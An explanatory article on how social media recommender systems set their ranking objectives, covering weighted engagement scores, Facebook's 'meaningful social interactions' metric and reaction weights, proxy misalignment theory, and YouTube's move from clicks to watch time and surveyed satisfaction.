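# Specifying and aligning the objectives of social media recommender systems

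## How a feed is ranked and where its objective lies

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Social media feeds, video sites, music services, news aggregators and online shops all use one. The first appeared in the mid-1990s, when readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, faced more posts than anyone could get through. GroupLens, an early system, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, then used the ratings of similar readers to predict what each person would like. It was hard to get people to rate everything they read, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking, first clicks and purchases, and later comments and watch time.

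This recorded behaviour is usually called engagement, and most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly by predictions of it. The operator of such a feed has to choose an objective, the quantity that engineers build or tune the system to increase. In a modern feed, that choice is made in several parts of the system, and following one request through it helps to locate them.

### From a thousand posts to one feed

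*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes what happens when an imaginary user called Juan opens the app. Since yesterday, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and his friend Saanvi has posted a video from her morning run. A Page he follows has an article about viewing the Milky Way, and his cooking Group has four new sourdough recipes. These and the other posts from his friends, Groups and Pages make up more than a thousand candidates for his feed. Facebook also brings back posts it ranked for him last time but he never reached, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends.

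Facebook first makes initial predictions about each candidate post and runs it through "integrity" processes, which deal with content that may break the rules. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts. In the main scoring pass, larger neural networks score each of these posts separately, and the list is sorted by score. A last pass adjusts for variety, so that Juan does not get one video after another. Facebook has about a second to do all this for any of more than two billion people, so the smaller models run first and the larger ones score only a small part of the pool.

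The code that X (2026) published in May for its For You feed still follows this outline. Candidates come from accounts the viewer follows and from a search of everyone else's posts for those that best match the viewer's history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The system combines these predictions into a score for each post, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. X's engineers report that they have removed every hand-designed feature and most rules of thumb, leaving the transformer to learn relevance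 from past engagement.

Moderation determines which posts may appear in a feed, and ranking determines their order. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a synthesis by 22 researchers from universities, companies and civil society, puts moderation first, where it defines the pool of items to be ranked. X's code puts part of it at the end, where a filter removes spam, violence and gore from the posts already selected. In either position, a moderation rule gives little help with ranking. A news feed should not promote falsehoods, as the preprint of the synthesis pointed out (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), but that rule doesn't determine which of the remaining stories to put on top.

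When a platform demotes a post, it leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people. Even a small demotion can reduce a post's reach almost as much as removal would, and neither the person who posted it nor their followers can easily tell. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan simulated demotion in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In his simplified network, lowering each user's chance of seeing a post by 10% barely changed its reach, while lowering it by 20% cut the reach tenfold. The exact figures mean little outside the simulation.

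### The score

At the centre of the process is a ranking score, the number the system gives to a post for one viewer. Its usual core is a weighted sum:

score(viewer, post) = Σ weight(reaction) × P(viewer has that reaction to the post)

The system multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. Reactions that signal dislike, such as blocking or reporting, have negative weights. Each probability is specific to one viewer and one post, so a weight of 5 on comments multiplies the chance that this viewer will comment, not the number of comments the post has already received. The comment weight therefore hardly affects the feed of someone who never comments, because their predicted probability of commenting is near zero.

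Lada and colleagues mention that Juan might be more likely to like Saanvi's video but more likely to comment on the Milky Way article. With made-up numbers, the conflict looks like this:

| Reaction | Weight | Probability, running video | Probability, Milky Way article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.23** | **0.25** |

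The article ranks narrowly above the video. If an engineer lowers the comment weight from 5 to 2, the video scores 0.20 and the article 0.07, so the video ranks first even though neither Juan nor the predictions about him have changed. The order flips at a comment weight of 4.6.

Many real formulas also include terms that do not come from the viewer's predicted behaviour, such as the credibility of a source. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, and it is one of the few public accounts of how companies make these choices.

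### Three places where the objective is set

The first is what engineers train the models to predict. A system with models for likes, comments and hides can weight only those predictions. If no model predicts whether Juan will be glad tomorrow that he watched the video, no choice of weights can make the feed favour posts he will be glad about, except by luck.

The weights are the second place where the objective lies, and the third is the test that a change has to pass before everyone gets it. In an A/B test, a company gives the changed system to a random group of users and compares them with a control group that stays on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. Somebody has to decide which difference counts as success. A team might also set "guardrails", which limit how far a change may push down some other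 measure.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a launch test typically runs for one or two weeks and measures clicks, impressions (the number of posts shown) and quality. Teams also have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a "holdback" group that never received the new features. The company has its own goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. So "the platform maximises engagement" could refer to the formula, the launch test, the team's longer-term goals or the company's goals, and it might be true of one but false of another.

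The goal written into a ranking score can conflict with the metric used to decide whether a change launches. In early 2021 Facebook trained models on user surveys to predict whether people would call a post "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and used them to demote posts predicted to be bad. The first version did suppress objectionable posts, but it also reduced the launch metric, how often people opened the app, so Facebook deployed a weaker version, as Narayanan recounts in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

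Short tests can also be misleading. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and at pages stuffed with adverts had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week test would have made the worse feed look better, even to a company that cared only about how much people used its product. Stray and colleagues note in the 2024 synthesis that people may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, far longer than most launch tests run.

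Engineers also can't simply calculate the weights that would keep people coming back in the long run. A company would need many large, long experiments to learn them, and could still test only a small part of the possible combinations. Ordinary usage data is plentiful but confounded, because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the data does not record. The platforms at the workshop had no agreed method for setting the weights.

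### What engagement stands in for

People often mix up three goals when they argue about feeds. Engagement, the easiest to define, consists of clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Quality, as Cunningham and colleagues use the word, is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as how informative or toxic a post is. User welfare is how good the feed is for a person's life on reflection, rather than how much they use it.

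Most critics of social media care chiefly about welfare, but it is also the hardest objective to use. Even large ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for a typical experiment to detect. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described the company's measures of user sentiment as often "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Welfare therefore seldom decides whether a change launches, even if the company would like it to. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these results don't prove feeds are harmless, because experiments on individual users miss effects such as changes in what publishers produce.

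So companies use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the goal they cannot measure directly. Engagement is a reasonable proxy up to a point, because people don't use a feed they never engage with. But a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The 2024 synthesis gives the example of school tests, whose scores mean less once pupils' progress depends on them and teachers begin teaching to the test. On a platform, this can happen in two ways. The ranking system searches an enormous pool of posts for whatever scores highest, including posts that score well without serving the goal, and the people who write posts learn what scores well and make more of it.

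There is evidence that engagement and quality conflict, particularly for political and health content. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The conflict is hard to measure from a live feed. If the feed already ranks on both, a low-quality post appears only when its predicted engagement is high, so engagement and quality could be negatively correlated among the posts people see even if they weren't in the whole pool. Many workshop participants still thought the conflict was real and large, though not universal.

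Zuckerberg's remark contrasts two kinds of evidence about what a person wants: revealed preferences, which we infer from what they do, and stated preferences, which they report when asked. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford gives the example of his own taste in music, where what he tells other people he likes differs from what he plays. Economists have tended to trust revealed preferences, because people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger.

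Revealed preference is useful for ranking a feed partly because behaviour is hard to fake and partly because platforms can collect many orders of magnitude more of it than survey data. But people act for reasons other than wanting the result, and the 2024 synthesis lists cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among them. Someone may linger on an infuriating video and wish afterwards that they hadn't. Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), conclude that we cannot learn what people want or what is best for them by watching their choices. A recent study of X's feed, reported in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the ranking system counts outrage as interest.

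Surveys have problems too, because answers shift with the wording, respondents give the reply that makes them look good, and few users want to fill in forms. Many platforms therefore train a model on the answers they get, use it to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add that prediction to the weighted sum. One platform told the workshop that such predictions typically correlate with real answers at only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Predicted survey answers are still a proxy, though perhaps for something closer to the goal.

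### Why researchers call it alignment

In AI research, the value alignment problem is that of making a system's behaviour fit the values of the person or group it acts for. It is hard because nobody can write down the right action for every case in advance, so designers write down an objective for the system to pursue instead. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) argued that recommender systems are a working example of this problem. They defined the recommender alignment problem as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. These goals may conflict.

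The paper uses the term "values engineering" for what companies were already doing about this, which was to train classifiers on examples that people had labelled according to some value. Clickbait was one of the first cases. Early systems often ranked by the chance of a click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article gave. As Partnership on AI put it, clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Engineers first tried better behavioural measures, such as how long a reader stayed on the page before coming back, or how clicks on a post compared with shares. These helped, but no simple hand-made measure captured the concept. Facebook, Flipboard and others then had people label examples of clickbait, trained a classifier on the labels, and used its output to measure and reduce the amount in the feed.

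Stray and colleagues break the pattern into steps. Designers first identify a problem and name it. They then operationalise it by creating a repeatable procedure for spotting instances, nearly always a classifier. Finally, they adjust the system, and their options closely match the three places where an objective is set. They can add the concept to the models' training, prefer changes that improve it when deciding on launches, or use it directly to remove or reorder items as the feed is served.

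This process has worked for a range of problems. The paper's main criticism is that it is reactive. Companies take problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months if not years. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Because someone inside the company must first notice a problem, the process also favours problems that designers and their friends encounter, along with the designers' own moral views.

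The 2024 synthesis is more of a practical guide, detailing how a team could build a value such as political diversity into a news feed, from choosing a metric to testing the change and guarding it against later reversals. It lists about thirty values, including privacy, entertainment and civic engagement, compiled with help from a workshop whose participants were almost all based in the United States. But its procedure starts after somebody has decided which value to favour. The synthesis describes how to make that decision fairly among users, creators, companies and everyone else as a major open problem. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that the usual design process goes wrong from the start, because users come in mainly to evaluate ideas that designers have already had. In an A/B test, users may not even know they are evaluating anything, and they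 can object only in ways that the company's metrics happen to record.

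## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

Facebook's best-known change of objective followed a fall in user activity. During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less, and a years-long decline in original posts continued. Some staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz reported this in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. They used internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had leaked. Other newsrooms later obtained the same documents, which became known as the Facebook Papers.

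Facebook's data scientists "never really figured out why metrics declined", one of them wrote in 2020, though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem. In May 2018 another employee suggested in a presentation that ranking itself might discourage personal posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe the presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee argued that a ranked feed hides most posts from people you have little in common with, so accepting a distant acquaintance as a friend has little downside. People end up with long lists of friends they barely know, and share less with them. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee accepted that people used Facebook less as soon as ranking was switched off.

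On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its main feed, the News Feed, would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and rank them higher. Because space in the feed was limited, people would see less from publishers and businesses.

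Facebook publicly justified the change on the grounds of well-being. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research on social media and health and said the company wanted to support relationships with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internally, managers also wanted to reverse the fall in comments and original posts. The two aims could fit together because, as an employee explained in a training video, people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

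### Turning "meaningful" into points

Staff had just over a month to decide what each interaction was worth. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some people's posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more original posts each kind of feedback would prompt. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

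| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave some event replies 30 points. A comment, share or message was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), and a share or message could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

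Facebook used MSI in two of the places where a platform sets its objective. The ranking formula favoured posts likely to produce these interactions, and teams used the total points to judge whether a change to the feed had succeeded.

The scale only partly followed the survey. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers. But many put a low value on having their posts reshared, and a reshare with a few words attached still earned 30 points. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. They found that the meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical effect on the people involved. Counting words doesn't measure these effects, so ten five-word insults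 between strangers would earn 90 points, as many as 90 likes from friends if friends' likes count in full.

MSI worked at first by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant ones. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, but an internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

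When data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. In India, MSI reduced the number of people using the Android app each day, and by the end of September Facebook had moved eleven countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

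### The downstream term

Most of a ranking score is based on predictions of what the viewer will do. Facebook also used a "downstream MSI" term, which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why the downstream term mattered. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of writing a 30-point comment on a friend's holiday photo, which adds 3 points to the photo's score. The same viewer has a 2% chance of resharing an inflammatory article, but the model predicts that a reshare would lead to 200 points' worth of comments and further shares. The downstream term alone adds 4 points to the article's score, so the article ranks above the photo even though the viewer is five times as likely to comment on the photo as to reshare the article.

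The score indirectly favoured posts that cause anger, because a comment attacking a post counted as much as one praising it, and each reshare increased the number of people who might join an argument. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to Hagey and Horwitz. In November 2018 another researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same problem at other popular publishers. The negative comments may not have caused the extra clicks, since a controversial story might attract both, but a system rewarding comments and clicks would still tend to promote such stories.

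### What publishers and parties started to post

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official. A recent BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that junk science and disturbing news were also doing well. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But the complaint was about which of its posts succeeded rather than its overall traffic, and Facebook's data scientists took it seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

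Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and there were related complaints from Taiwan and India. But these parties were explaining their own behaviour, and an algorithm is convenient to blame. An outside firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43%, but this is even harder to interpret, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence.

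Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes this kind of adaptation the main thing to study. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. This change could happen even if seeing a ranked feed for a few months barely changed anyone's opinions, as in some of the experiments on the 2020 US election. An experiment that gives some users a different feed would largely miss it, because both groups still see posts from the same publishers and parties, who write for the ranking that most people have.

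### What staff proposed

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Staff later focused on the score's downstream term. In early tests, reducing that term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020.

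Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked to go further. According to Stepanov's April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was a problem because the proposal was meant to remove interactions that the metric should never have rewarded, so MSI would probably fall if it succeeded.

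Civic and health posts were also a narrower category than they sound. A classifier had to recognise them first, and it missed many in the "at-risk" countries, where Facebook was most worried about violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, announced a test of three changes that did not depend on recognising what a post was about:

- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
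- a demotion for posts at least two reshares away from the original
- removing the downstream term for every post

The plan covered 4% of users, with 3% in test groups and 1% in a control group, for one month in most of the highest-priority at-risk countries, excluding the United States. Staff would compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential" content, MSI and visits to learn which change to use in a crisis. The note contains no results. In the comments, one employee pointed out that the evidence linking deep reshares to misinformation came only from the US. A colleague replied that demoting them had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but didn't say by how much.

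### The angry reaction

Facebook took three years to fix the weight it gave emoji reactions. In 2017 it counted each of the five new reactions, including "angry", as much as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, reports that one employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. It also reports that Zuckerberg suggested in a public reply that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, although the system would then show them more such posts.

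In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality news, civic misinformation and posts against vaccines. Staff proposed lower weights for the reactions that appeared most often on such posts, but a plan to apply this worldwide failed at the last minute. The plan would have required executives to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another said that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it.

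In 2020 further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, then in September set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. According to another internal Facebook document, public policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes too.

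After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the best evidence in the case that a badly chosen weight, rather than users' tastes, caused some of the harm. Staff had spent years debating a trade-off between reducing harm and keeping users active, but there was none, at least for this weight.

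Facebook often halved the score of a post it considered harmful, but this did not always move the post down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, while the average post scored a few hundred. A post with a billion points would still rank at the top after its score was halved.

### The company's defence

Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since earlier ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested three versions before launch. Facebook's internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* argued in autumn 2021 that polarization in the United States had been rising for decades before social media, and had fallen in several countries where social media was popular. Divisive posts also spread on messaging apps that do no ranking. One of the 2020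 election studies listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* found that reshares amplified political news without a detectable effect on beliefs.

These are good reasons to doubt that MSI divided whole countries. They don't address the narrower criticism from Facebook's own staff that the score promoted posts many people disliked and gave publishers a reason to make more of them. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes a fairer point in the company's favour. Engineers had to give each of five new signals some weight, and the emojis did express stronger feelings than a like, so the first guess was reasonable. But the company's own data scientists linked the "angry" reaction to harmful posts in 2019, so it is harder to excuse leaving it worth four likes until 2020.

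### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about what happens when a system optimises only some of the things a person values. They assume that:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute of the world they care about
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another
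- the proxy rises with each attribute it includes and ignores at least one other
- the system keeps increasing the proxy towards its highest possible value

The first result is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise the proxy again.

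That alone need not be bad for the person, who might gain more than they lose. The second result shows when they must end up worse off. It assumes that for any level of utility, however low, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. One state in the set must have the highest proxy value. From there, the system can still trade away some of an omitted attribute for a higher proxy value, as long as that attribute has room to fall. The new state has a higher proxy value than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, and its utility must be below the given level. Since this is true for any level, the loss has no limit if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns, together with a few technical conditions, are enough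 to satisfy the assumption.

The paper's own example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. If the feed starts out diverse and good for the community, with starting values chosen here for illustration, it could develop like this:

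| | Start | Partly optimised | Fully optimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Diversity | 6.78 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Well-being | 6.78 | 5.00 | 0 |
| **Proxy (first two)** | **4.00** | **10.00** | **14.14** |
| **Utility (all four)** | **17.56** | **20.00** | **14.14** |

Utility first rises with the proxy, then falls below where it started. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being stop at zero.

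Part of this fits Facebook well. Space in a feed is limited, MSI left out accuracy and civility, and early gains came before complaints about quality. But the theorem describes a proxy that leaves attributes out, and MSI also mismeasured what it included. In the model, more of an included attribute is always good for the person, other things equal. A hostile comment counted towards MSI without being a meaningful interaction, so part of the damage did not require a trade-off. The angry reaction also suggests that Facebook was not at the model's limit, where restoring an omitted attribute would require giving something else up.

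The model has a single person with a single utility function, so it leaves out the disagreements among Facebook's users, the company's own interests, and the publishers who adapted their posts to suit the ranking. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result for far more capable systems with a fixed objective. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been benign and that designers can usually correct them.

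Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse correction as a remedy. If the system makes small changes and wastes no resources, a person can keep increasing their utility by regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most to them per unit of resource. Facebook often revised its weights. However, the guarantee depends on choosing each update by the person's real utility, and Zuckerberg made changes to the downstream term conditional on their effect on MSI.

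### Ranking goals since then

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Ranking changes made news less visible on the site between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The company changed its approach again after the 2024 election. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that in 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, switched off the classifiers that demoted likely hoaxes in the United States, although its own analyses had found that they could cut a hoax's reach by more than 90%.

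Less is public about what the feed is meant to maximise in 2026. Facebook was not publishing its weights when Merrill and Oremus wrote about them in 2021. Facebook has added controls that let people describe what they want to see in plain language. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that Meta has also agreed to new features and settings for teenagers in a dispute with almost all the US states' attorneys general. These later decisions don't reveal whether MSI is still a goal or how much a comment counts.

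## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveyed satisfaction

YouTube has changed the objective of its recommendations at least twice, and much of the detail comes from its own engineers' papers. In 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, which few people used. YouTube later designed its search results and suggestions to increase views, so videos did well if people clicked on them.

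Clicks were a flawed measure because people who couldn't find the right video clicked more. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommendation system, gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on several videos with promising titles, but find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. If the sixth video is the right one, YouTube counts six views, although a good recommendation would have led to just one.

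In 2012 YouTube switched from clicks to watch time. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told video makers that its suggestions would now favour videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on the videos they watched next. It argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue. Views immediately fell by 20%, while viewing time rose. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention also rose in the long run, but the source they cite, Goodrow's post, mentions only the fall in views.

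### Predicting minutes with a click model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube put watch time into its ranking score. YouTube's engineers started with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no event such as a click. It estimates the odds of a click, which are the probability that the viewer clicks divided by the probability that they don't. The engineers then weighted the training examples so that each showing of a video counts once if the viewer didn't click, and in proportion to the minutes watched if they did.

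To see why this predicts viewing time, take N impressions that look identical to the model. Viewers clicked on k of them and watched for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. The model must give all of them the same click probability p, and training picks the p that minimises

loss = −(ΣTᵢ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression is ΣTᵢ / N, since ignored impressions contribute zero minutes. The two fractions differ only in the denominator, so they are nearly equal when clicks are rare. When ranking videos, YouTube therefore used the model's odds as its estimate of expected watch time. With made-up numbers for 1,000 impressions of each video:

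| | Misleading title | Match highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average minutes per click | 1 | 5 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Odds learned by the model** | **0.11** | **0.21** |

When videos are ranked by these odds instead of by clicks, the highlights replace the misleading video in first place. The estimate is 11% too high for the misleading video and 4% too high for the highlights, so it slightly favours videos that people click on often.

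Covington and Adams tested the model on pairs of videos from the same page, one clicked and one ignored. If the model scored the ignored video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as an error. Giving clicked and ignored impressions equal weight in training raised the error by 4.1%. This shows that weighting clicked videos by watch time helped the model predict viewing time, but not that the viewing was worthwhile. YouTube already ran surveys, but the engineers trained the model that selects candidate videos on completed watches because they had orders of magnitude more of these than survey responses.

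### What a minute leaves out

Some video makers responded to the watch-time objective by making longer videos. YouTube told them this might not work, because viewers could get bored and leave. But a study of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, suggests that it could. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei et al., 2022) found that people spent more time on longer videos, and that the app's recommendations shifted steadily towards them over 11 months. Weighting training examples by watch time can worsen this bias, because long viewings dominate the training and the model predicts short ones poorly.

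One solution was to group videos of similar length and predict how a viewer's watch time would rank within the group. A viewer who finishes a 30-second clip then counts as very interested. The system converts the predicted rank back into minutes. Kuaishou launched this version, which predicted watch time more accurately, but it was still designed to increase watch time.

People can regret the time they spend watching videos, and better predictions don't solve this problem. Goodrow writes of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, but an hour of either adds the same amount to watch time.

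### Valued watch time

A YouTube spokeswoman said the company changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys (Fortune, 2019). YouTube seems to have kept watch time as an objective alongside satisfaction, because Covington and Adams wrote that year that the ranking objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time.

In the surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time they spent on it as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Suppose the system predicts that a viewer will spend 12 minutes on one video, with a 30% chance of a high rating, and 6 minutes on another, with an 80% chance. Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a high rating gives 3.6 valued minutes for the first video and 4.8 for the second, so the second scores higher despite its shorter viewing time.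 Goodrow's post gives no formula, and the real calculation is surely more complicated.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that predicts engagement and satisfaction separately. The engagement predictions include clicks and watch time, and the satisfaction predictions include likes, dismissals and ratings. This definition of satisfaction is broader than survey answers alone because it also covers recorded behaviour such as likes.

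One neural network makes all these predictions, which saves computing time but can reduce accuracy if the things it predicts are only weakly related. The engineers divided part of the network into smaller networks called "experts" and trained the model to combine them differently for each prediction. They also added a small side network to estimate how much a video's position affected people's responses. Without it, the model could overestimate how much people liked videos that were shown at the top of the list.

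The system then multiplies the predictions together, with a weight for each. Engineers tuned these weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, so someone at YouTube still had to judge how much viewing time to give up for a better rating.

YouTube doesn't want to recommend some videos even if viewers find them satisfying. Goodrow gives the example of a video claiming the Earth is flat, which viewers may report being very satisfied with. For news and information, YouTube relies on human evaluators to judge how authoritative videos are and whether they come close to breaking its rules. It trains models on these judgements, promotes authoritative videos and demotes "borderline" ones. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US watch time on the borderline videos it recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. Goodrow says surveys show that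 only a small minority of viewers find such videos satisfying, and for them YouTube puts its own judgement ahead of both what they watch and what they say they like.

### Filling in the missing answers

Like other platforms, YouTube uses a model to predict the survey answers it doesn't get. It checks the predictions against real answers held out of the training data. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu et al., 2025) explains in more detail how Google researchers did this on a large, unnamed platform. The method is probably close to YouTube's, because *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2024) cites an earlier version of *Reward Shaping* when it defines YouTube's satisfaction metric.

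The platform asks people to rate something they recently watched or read. About 2% respond, which leaves one rating for every few thousand records of engagement. That is too little data to train a large model alone, so the researchers trained one network to both recommend items and predict ratings. A small added part predicted ratings from what the rest of the network was learning about users and items, and the researchers trained only this part on the survey data. The network estimated a rating for every item a person had consumed, and the researchers rewarded its recommendations for a mix of estimated satisfaction and engagement.

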